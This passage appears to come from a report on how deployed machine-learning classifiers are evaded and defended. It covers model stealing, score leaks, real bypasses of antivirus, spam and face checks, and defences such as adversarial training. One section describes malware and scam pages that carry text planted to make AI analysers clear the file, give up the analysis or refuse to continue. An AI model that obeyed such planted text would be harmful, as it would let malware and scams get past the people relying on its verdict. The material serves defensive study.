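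Decision trees need a different method because their scores don't change smoothly. A tree sorts each input into one of a limited number of end points, called leaves, each with its own label and confidence value. The attacker uses these two values to recognise the leaf, then varies one feature at a time to find where the tree switches to another leaf. For a tree with 318 leaves, this took 29,609 queries.

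Once an attacker has stolen a model's weights, they can work out on their own computer how best to change a payment to evade the model, without making any test purchases. Tramèr and colleagues mention this danger for spam filters, malware detectors and similar systems, though they tested only stealing models, not using the copies for evasion.

### What an eavesdropper can do with other people's predictions

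In the side-channel experiments above, the attacker submitted the inputs and measured the responses, but an eavesdropper on the bank's connection can't choose the inputs.

Without the payment details, leaked predictions are almost useless for evasion. The eavesdropper can estimate how often the service raises an alarm, but has no input-output pairs to train a surrogate model on.

The danger is much greater if the inputs leak too, as they might from a log or a compromised gateway. An attacker who has the inputs and their exact scores doesn't need to choose the queries. A stolen log of a few thousand payments could be enough to recover the linear fraud model if the payments varied enough to separate the effects of its 1,000 features. Real payments vary less than the random inputs Tramèr and colleagues used, and the attacker couldn't learn the weight of a feature that never changes in the log.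 But the attacker would probably still learn how the model treats ordinary payments, which are the ones a thief wants to imitate.

A log that contains only labels is less useful. The best label-only methods choose inputs close to the decision boundary, and Tramèr and colleagues found that training on random inputs worked clearly worse. An eavesdropper can't choose which payments the model classifies, and few of them will be close to the boundary. They also can't use the method for decision trees, because it requires changing one feature at a time.

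The thief and the eavesdropper could also work together. The thief makes a payment, and the eavesdropper picks out the model's response, perhaps by its time. If the eavesdropper learns only the label, they gain little, because the thief already knows whether the payment went through. The label would still show whether the model or some other rule caused a refusal. At a bank where the model scores payments after they are authorised, it would also reveal an alarm that the thief might not otherwise notice.

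Leaked scores would help the thief much more. Suppose one attempt scores 0.9 and the next scores 0.7. The bank blocks both, so they look the same from the checkout, but a thief who saw the scores would know that the second attempt came closer to approval. The thief could then use a score-based attack instead of a label-only one. Each attempt would still require a real card, and most would still raise an alarm.

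### Rounding the scores

A service can round its scores so that small changes to the input don't change the reported score. In the linear fraud model, the laptop purchase scores 0.7685. If an attacker raises one feature by 0.1 in one query and lowers it by 0.1 from its original value in another, the two scores differ by about 0.0007. Both round to 0.77 at two decimal places, so the simplest way of estimating the gradient fails.

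The attacker can respond by moving many features at once. If all 1,000 features move by 0.1 in random directions, the score typically changes by about 0.011. Moving them all the opposite way and comparing the two scores doubles the difference to about 0.022, which is visible after rounding. Each comparison gives information about a combination of features, so the attacker needs many comparisons to work out each feature's effect. A full gradient estimate already required many comparisons, so rounding to two places makes the attack more awkward but not impractical.

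Rounding also introduces errors into the equations for stealing the model. Near a score of 0.77, it can shift the right-hand side of the equation by up to 0.028, while moving one feature by a standard deviation changes the left-hand side by only 0.02. A customer who can query the service can overcome this by submitting extreme values, such as ten standard deviations. An eavesdropper can't choose the inputs and would need many more payments to average out the errors. Rounding may therefore protect the model more against someone reading a leaked log than against an attacker who submits queries.

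The bank would lose little by rounding its scores to two decimal places. It could still apply a threshold of 0.5 and rank the riskiest payments. All scores below 0.005 would become zero, which matters only if someone wants to compare payments that the model scores as very safe. Stripe's scores, which are whole numbers up to 99, are already about this coarse.

### Returning only labels

Removing the scores altogether slows the attacker more. In Tramèr and colleagues' logistic regression tests, it raised the average number of queries from 41 to 827. Lowd and Meek's older method for linear models needed about 2,050. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so even 2,050 queries would have cost only about 20 cents. Surrogates and boundary attacks also work with labels alone, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent evasion.

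Returning only labels hurts the bank much more than rounding does. In the earlier batch of ten payments, the bank could catch the second fraud by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. With only labels, it can't lower the threshold or combine the score with its own rules. Its analysts also can't start with the most suspicious cases, which is a serious problem when they have time to check only a few a day.

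Removing scores from the fraud-scoring service's responses would mainly hurt the bank, because the thief at the checkout never sees a score anyway. The bank would do better to keep the scores and restrict who can read them. Removing scores makes more sense for a service that anyone can query, such as a public image filter, where attackers and honest users receive the same response.

### Delaying the verdict

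A delay slows an attack in proportion to the number of times the attacker must wait for an answer before choosing the next query. RayS works mostly one query at a time, so if a service held back each verdict for an hour, 328 queries in a row would take nearly two weeks. A delay slows HopSkipJump less, because it can submit a batch of random changes together and wait once for all the answers. It hardly slows the attack on logistic regression with exact scores, because the attacker can send every query without waiting for an answer.

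Few honest users would accept such a delay at a shop checkout. It would be easier to manage for a website that reviews uploaded pictures or a lender that takes a day to decide on a loan. An online shop might also accept an order at once and cancel it before dispatch if the model flags it. A thief would then have to wait to learn the model's decision, but so would an honest customer whose order the model wrongly flagged.

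A separate defence is to add delays that hide processing time. Biton and colleagues warn that random delays have to be about as large as the time differences they are meant to hide. Making every response equally slow was easy for the microcontroller, but YOLOv3's duplicate-removal step can take minutes or hours in the worst case. That delay would be too long for a program that has to recognise pedestrians in real time. Biton and colleagues suggest using newer detectors that don't need this step.

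## How are deployed classifiers evaded in practice?

In the documented cases, criminals have evaded deployed classifiers with wigs, altered logos and hijacked cameras rather than gradient-based attacks. The more technical attacks on commercial products come mostly from researchers.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) labels each case study an exercise or an incident. Its July 2026 version has 68 case studies, of which 18 are incidents. In five of the incidents, someone tried to make a deployed system misjudge an input. Three of these involved identity checks, one a phishing detector, and one language models that analyse malware. Most of the 18 concern something other than evasion, such as stolen credentials or poisoned software. The incident label doesn't always mean a crime, since MITRE also applies it to the case of an outside researcher who got into the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition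 company, through a badly configured server.

### The Cylance antivirus bypass

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get most malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus products, which used a neural network to classify files. The researchers had access to the product. According to MITRE, they read Cylance's patents and public talks, then turned on detailed logging, which exposed the reputation scores behind each verdict. They used these scores to work out which properties counted for or against a file. They also found a second model that could override the neural network's verdict by classifying a file as safe.

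They then added text typical of trusted files to the end of malicious ones. The malicious code stayed the same, so the programs still worked.

The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the concatenation bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50%. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant because an unsophisticated attacker could easily find a working bypass at either rate.

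Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, as Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* reports. Cylance still released a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It based this on attacks against neural networks in other fields, and said it knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. A 2021 exercise by the antivirus company Kaspersky supports the prediction. Its researchers attacked one of the company's own malware models, knowing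 which features it used but without access to the model, and most of their modified files escaped detection. Cylance's overruling model was unusual, however, so other products may be harder to bypass this way.

### The Proofpoint email filter

Another demonstration from 2019 comes closest to the combination of leaked outputs and evasion discussed in the previous section. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its model's scores into the headers of the messages it checked. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a surrogate on them.

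The score they copied usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. They searched the surrogate for influential words and found that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software" and "unsub" lowered it. The real filter gave higher scores to emails written with this knowledge.

A sender can't normally see the headers that a recipient's email filter adds. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores in these headers could reach the sender in bounce messages, which some mail systems send when an address doesn't exist.

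Proofpoint disputed how much the attack achieved. It said that the engine handled only spam, not viruses, that the copied score was an intermediate value that did not directly determine which messages were blocked, and that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. MITRE describes the result as a bypass of the filter, but if Proofpoint is right about the intermediate score, a better score did not guarantee delivery.

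The company rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The rating covers the leak but not the evasion it was meant to enable. The recommended fix also dealt with the leak. Customers were advised to reject mail for nonexistent addresses and were told they could remove the header without making the filter less effective.

### Wigs and hijacked cameras

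Criminals have defeated face verification to commit fraud. Two people in Shanghai got past the face check on the local tax office's online system and collected $77 million through a scheme that began in 2018. They bought personal details and high-definition photos on the black market and used software to turn the photos into videos with effects such as blinking. Modified phones then fed these videos to the tax system in place of the camera's picture. The pair used the accounts they opened to send fake invoices from a shell company.

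The attackers could replace the whole picture of their own faces rather than slightly alter it, so a perturbation budget has no meaning in a case like this.

In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. The state used a company called ID.me to verify claimants by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The man got fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. He received at least $3.4 million before ID.me and the state identified the fraud. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another case.

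The face comparison in that case may have been correct, since both photos showed the same man. The system failed because it accepted the forged licence. Making the face model more robust to adversarial examples would not have prevented this.

In October 2024 the security company Cato Networks reported that a group was selling criminals a tool called ProKYC, which creates fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE calls this an incident, although its entry describes how a buyer could use the tool rather than a particular theft. The same year, a team at the identity-verification company iProov demonstrated that face-swapped video could pass live face checks on mobile phones.

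### Phishing pages and the argument against gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers generally prefer low-effort tricks to optimisation. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector that its customers were using.

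In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques that have been known for decades, such as manually altering a company's logo.

According to MITRE, the altered logos fooled the model that recognises imitations of a brand, but other parts of the detector, which look for signs such as login forms, still flagged the pages.

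Apruzzese and colleagues consider this distinction central, and give another example in Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer would struggle to use it as feedback and may not even know that a model was involved.

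In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Submission dates are only a rough guide to effort, but they suggest that saving queries can take a lot of time, which a criminal would also have to spend.

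Academic research has mostly ignored such costs. The researchers reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a tweet they reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that in cybercrime, building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace is more expensive than the optimisation.

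### Would anyone notice a gradient attack?

This evidence is consistent with gradient attacks being rare, but also with their being hard to recognise. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They call for research on forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after the fact. Without such methods, a company that finds a phishing page its classifier missed is unlikely to know how the attacker designed it.

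The phishing data is also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker who can compute gradients has good reason to push the score well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues did in their experiments. The detector would then confidently classify the page as legitimate, and the page would never reach the experts who check doubtful cases. The sample shows that simple tricks are common among the doubtful cases, but it could easily miss the most successful optimised attacks.

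Newer papers add little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It also argues that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and aren't supposed to be able to query it, and that the features are too closely linked to change freely. Those are sound reasons to expect few gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors, but they apply less well to an antivirus product that anyone can install.

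An attacker can also use random search, which needs no gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out for malware. Evidence that nobody computes gradients would therefore not rule out random search.

Sophos investigators found a repository with tools for repeatedly revising malware and testing it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. An attacker with their own copy of a detector can fail many times without losing an account or a stolen card, although a product that reports suspicious files to its maker may expose the attacker.

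AI had only a limited part in developing the malware, mainly coordinating the work and supporting experiments. The method for getting past the products came from structured engineering. This is evidence that attackers test systematically, but it doesn't show how often a language model can write a variant that a commercial detector misses. Public measurements of that success rate appear scarce.

### Text addressed to AI analysers

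Since 2025, attackers have also tried prompt injection, in which text in a file poses as an instruction to the language model examining it. Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and such a model reads any text in the file alongside its own instructions. Prompt injection is a form of evasion when its purpose is to produce a wrong verdict or stop the analysis.

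| Case | Reported | Purpose of the text | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, a malware prototype | June 2025 | Make the model report that it found no malware | Failed on the models tested |
| Scam advertisement | December 2025 | Make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement | No confirmed success |
| Hades, malicious Python packages | June 2026 | Make an AI scanner refuse to continue | No measured success |
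| Gaslight, malware for Macs | June 2026 | Make the model abandon or shorten its analysis | Attempt only |

The security company Check Point found Skynet after someone in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs. The malware was unfinished. It collected files from the computer and displayed them but didn't send them to anyone.

A scam advertisement sold "military glasses" on a page with fake comments and a fake discount. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, counted 24 injection attempts on one page, many of them in text hidden from human visitors. Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass", but "attempted bypass" would be more accurate because the group says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer.

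Gaslight is the most elaborate of the four. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes it with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned malware. The file contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials and full disks, formatted like those of an analysis tool. They are meant to make the model respond as if its own session were failing.

VirusTotal's static scanners had still not flagged the file in late June, but this is weak evidence of whether the injection works, since conventional scanners don't follow written instructions. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, the messages cause tools to misread or abort the analysis, "enabling data theft", but SentinelLABS reports no such result.

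The Hades malware stole passwords and access keys from software developers. It spread through PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The security company Socket initially found 37 malicious files in 19 packages, according to The Hacker News (2026), and SC Media reported another 23 package versions soon afterwards.

Some files in one malware campaign began with text about biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to read on before it reached the malicious code. The text of Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* says only that this "might" stop cursory checks, but Zscaler, a security company, lists AI-based scanning among the protections that the campaign bypassed. Socket, another security company, still found the packages. Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on whether the scanner passes files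 that it can't finish checking.

Emails can carry such text too, but the email cases in ATLAS are demonstrations against office assistants, and most aim to steal data rather than get past a filter. In EchoLeak, for instance, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

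The best measurement of how often models obey planted text comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Many had purposes other than fraud, such as protecting a site's content or detecting bots. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, smaller models given the page as plain text complied most often, at rates of up to 8%. Models complied less often when they received the page with its structure intact.

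Eight per cent is low for one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If 24 attempts each had an independent 8% chance, at least one would succeed 86% of the time:

1 − 0.92²⁴ ≈ 0.86

A model that ignores one attempt will probably ignore similar ones on the same page, so the attempts are not independent and the true figure for the scam advertisement would be lower. The tests also covered all kinds of instructions, and a model built to judge malware or advertisements might be more or less resistant.

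### Is there a real case of output snooping?

The July 2026 version of ATLAS contains no case of someone intercepting a service's predictions on their way to the recipient. The closest real incident was in September 2025, when someone posing as the email company Postmark altered a package that let AI agents send emails, so that it copied every email to them. The package had more than 1,000 downloads a week. The attacker obtained the output of AI systems, but that output was correspondence rather than labels or scores.

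In an exercise called AIKatz, researchers at Lumia Security took login tokens from the memory of desktop chatbot programs, which gave them access to the victim's conversations but required access to the victim's computer first. Some of the third-party routers that Liu and colleagues tested also read the traffic they carried, but the routers' operators wanted credentials, and nothing indicates that they wanted predictions.

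How much the lack of a recorded case means depends on how likely anyone would be to discover and report one. If d is the probability that ongoing snooping would have become public by now, then:

odds after finding no report = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that such snooping occurs. If d, the chance of finding a report when snooping does occur, is 90%, then finding no report lowers the probability of snooping from 50% to about 9%. If d is 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%.

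For output snooping, d is probably low. An observer who copies packets changes nothing that the bank or its customers would notice, while the frauds in Shanghai and California left money missing. If someone stole fraud scores from an exposed log, the company would probably report it as an ordinary data breach, and it might never appear in a collection of attacks on AI.

There may also be few cases because attackers can usually steal something more valuable than predictions. Someone who can read the bank's unencrypted traffic gets the payment details as well as the scores, and stolen payment details are easier to sell.

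## Which defences against evasion hold up, and how far?

No known defence makes a classifier immune to evasion. Adversarial training has the best record, but the top-ranked model on one standard set of small photographs still misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack. Some other defences offer guarantees that cover only small changes to the input, and others catch only attackers who probe the service repeatedly. A bank may still be able to make evasion unprofitable, which is easier than making its model robust.

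### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model to reduce its loss on past examples. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each example first, then adjusts the model to classify the attacked version correctly. This gives a problem with two parts:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the same attacker's problem as before, and developers usually solve it with a few steps of PGD. In the outer part, the developer searches for parameters θ that keep the average loss low despite the attack.

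In the linear fraud model, moving all 1,000 features by 0.1 lowered the laptop purchase's fraud probability to 0.31. If the bank kept the same weights, it could catch the altered purchase only by blocking every payment that scores above about 0.3, including genuine ones that now go through. Adversarial training can do better because it also changes the weights, but where frauds and genuine payments look alike, the bank must still choose between missing some frauds and blocking some genuine payments.

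The results therefore depend heavily on the chosen budget. If the thief controls only 50 features, the same attack barely lowers the score, and the bank can protect against it with few extra false alarms.

The training also takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step at nine times the usual amount when each attack takes ten steps. Their best model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to learn to sort pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes.

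Training with a single-step attack takes much less compute than training with a multi-step one, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist that attack and loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that failed this way in half of its runs without a safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method still did better, but it used several times as much compute.

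### The RobustBench leaders

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks robust image classifiers by testing them all with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes the Square Attack and two improved versions of PGD. The table shows the leading entry for each dataset and budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the full range.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
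|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary models score zero on this test. The one that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and 0% of attacked ones. Adversarial training therefore helps a lot, and it has improved. The 2018 model by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 test, about 30 points below the leading model, by Bartoldson and colleagues.

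Progress on the strongest defences seems to have slowed. In April 2026, none of the ten best CIFAR-10 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard was newer than 2024. But the site lists only submitted models, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

A high score also applies only to the kind of change tested. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 photographs with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained models. Fog is an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helps on average across the common kinds of image damage. But a bank that hardened its model against small changes to every feature could easily leave it weaker against other kinds of change.

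### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely mention how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made that comparison for nearly all of 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points and the other two hardly change.

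The best robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 leader is 1.1 points behind the ordinary model on the same leaderboard, but this gap understates the loss because the ordinary model is a smaller network trained without synthetic images. Another entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an accurate one and reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack.

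Even one percentage point more errors could be too much for a bank. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments, a service that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones had a precision of about 7%. If robust training raised that 1% to 2%, the number of false alarms would double to 1,998 and precision would fall to about 4%. The bank would have to deal with the extra false alarms every day, whether or not anybody attacked.

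### Would larger models close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets that varied in size and quality, then fitted curves to predict how robust accuracy would change with more computing. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast GPUs of the time.

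People also score about 90%, because some attacks change what the picture shows. The researchers looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong and judged 727 invalid, meaning that the original label no longer clearly fitted. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points either way, so the invalid images don't explain why the model trails people. The human figures are rough because they come from three members of the research team and assume that people would correctly label every image that the model got right.

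Increasing a model's size helps more against cruder changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models against alterations such as coloured geometric masks, added objects and changes of artistic style. The attacks did not use the models' gradients and had no limit on how much they could change an image. Attack success rates were about 13 percentage points lower on average for models with ten times as many parameters, but only about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. The two effects are hard to separate because large models tend to be trained on large datasets. The best model, DINOv2-G, still failed on 10.3% of the images it would otherwise have got right.

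### Randomized smoothing

Robust accuracy shows only how well a model withstands the attacks it was tested on, whereas randomized smoothing guarantees that no attack within a stated distance of the original input will change the prediction. The service adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the returned label if a large majority of copies received that label.

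Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the guarantee extends when the noise is Gaussian:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, measured as straight-line (L2) distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The most common label under the noise has probability p_A, and the second most common has probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.993) is 2.46.

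Suppose the bank smooths the linear fraud model with σ = 0.5 and classifies 1,000 noisy copies of the laptop purchase. If every copy comes back "fraud", the bank can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which leaves at most 0.007 for "legitimate". The certified radius is then:

R = 0.25 × (2.46 + 2.46) = 1.23

No change to the payment with a total length below 1.23 can get it approved. The true distance to the decision boundary is 1.90, the length of the change that moves all 1,000 features by 0.06. A larger number of noisy copies would bring the certificate closer to 1.90, but 1,000 model runs per payment is already a lot when a bank has only milliseconds to decide.

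The standard certificate also assumes that the attacker can move equally far in any direction. In this model, a thief who changed only the price would have to change it by 60 standard deviations to get the laptop approved, but the certificate covers only 1.23 standard deviations, or €369 if one standard deviation is €300. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later methods use uneven noise to certify regions that extend further in some directions than others. The same survey mentions a series of negative results about smoothing.

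The guaranteed distances on images are tiny. Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 distance of 0.5. If an attacker spread that distance evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value would change by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The RobustBench test for ImageNet allows an L2 distance about twelve times as large.

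A certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same within a certified radius, but the label may be wrong. The fraud that scored 0.35 in the earlier batch of ten payments could receive a valid certificate for "legitimate". Payments are also hard to smooth because some features, such as card brand, have no intermediate values. The thief's change of address may also alter several features at once by more than any certified radius.

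Some methods instead train a network so that a computer can prove its robustness. RobustBench includes one such network from 2020, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above the proven minimum. But the network classified only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the figure for an ordinary model.

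### Catching the attacker's queries

Another kind of defence leaves the model unchanged and tries to detect an attacker searching for an input that evades it. Attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one input, which ordinary users seldom do. A stateful detector stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and flags any new query that closely resembles an earlier one. Blacklight, one of the best-known stateful detectors, compares queries across all accounts, so an attacker can't escape it by opening new accounts.

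*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced OARS, a way around these detectors. The attacker first submits test queries and uses the rejections to learn how different two inputs must be for the detector to miss the resemblance, then adjusts an existing attack to keep its queries at least that far apart. The researchers adapted six attacks and tried them on Blacklight and three similar detectors, using photographs, faces and malware. Against each detector, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time. Reconfiguring the detectors didn't stop the attacks, which adapted to the new settings.

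OARS only works if the attacker can tell when the detector has flagged a query. A service that passed flagged cases to an analyst without notifying the user would withhold that signal. A bank can do this more easily than a public image filter, which has to answer at once.

False alarms are a harder problem for the bank. Two nearly identical photographs from different users are suspicious, but thousands of honest customers may buy the same €900 laptop in the same week. A detector strict enough to flag a thief's five attempts with five cards would probably flag those customers too.

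Query detection cannot catch a transfer attack prepared entirely on a surrogate, because the service receives only one query and has no others to compare it with. Such attacks fail more often than those refined through repeated queries, so a detector that forces attackers to rely on them still lowers their chance of success.

### Why so many published defences failed

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The inventors of these defences had usually tested them with standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack for it, known as an adaptive attack.

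The most common mistake is to assume that a model is hard to attack because its gradient is hard to use. Suppose the bank rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring a payment. A tiny change to a feature usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. The test would find no successful attack. But a thief can calculate the changes using the same model without the rounding, move every feature by 0.1 as before, and still lower z by 2.0.

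Other defences hide the gradient by adding randomness or by running an optimisation on each input before classifying it. Croce and colleagues generally exclude such defences from RobustBench, because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They exempt methods with a provable guarantee, such as smoothing.

Even with these rules, a fixed set of attacks can overestimate a model's robustness. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to an already robust network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and would have led the table. An attack adapted to the filter reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the same network's score without the filter. A more persistent attack reduced the score of another defence, k-winners-take-all, from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest score anyone has found for each.

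*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. It argues that testing of language-model defences is worse than testing of image-classifier defences was a decade ago.

### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive testing takes expert time, which is one reason authors skip it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents could do the work. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a set limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original value.

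The benchmark has 51 real defences, taken from researchers' published code, and 24 tidy versions written for a self-study course. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, the benchmark's developers could get the code to run for only 46.

The table combines figures from the first version of the paper, in March 2025, with those in *AutoAdvExBench* as published later that year.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
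|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The agents struggled mostly with messy code rather than robust models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11 of those. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. A defence may therefore have survived these agents only because its code was hard to work with.

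These results are also for 2025 models, and later ones would very likely do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a company could afford to try this on its own classifier before deploying it, and so could an attacker with a copy of the classifier.

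### Is robustness getting harder to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field is worse off than it was ten years ago. It has made slow progress even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and has since moved to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Defences are harder to test on chatbots than on image classifiers. It is easy to check whether an altered picture of a cat still gets the label "cat", but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. There is also no natural perturbation budget, because attackers can write whatever they like. The companies that run the leading models change them without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier tests on the same model.

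How much of this applies to a deployed classifier depends on its inputs. The fraud model has a fixed list of features and two possible answers, and the bank usually finds out later which answer was right. A language model that checks suspicious files for malware also has two possible answers, but the attacker can put any text in the file, so no robust accuracy figure at a stated budget could cover the prompt injections that malware authors have been trying since 2025. A company that replaces an ordinary classifier with a language model therefore loses much of its ability to measure the system's robustness.

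Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument. One is that the field looks less successful because it now works on real security problems, after years of using small pixel changes as a simplified substitute. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but think that resistance to the best attacks has barely improved.

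### Raising the attacker's cost

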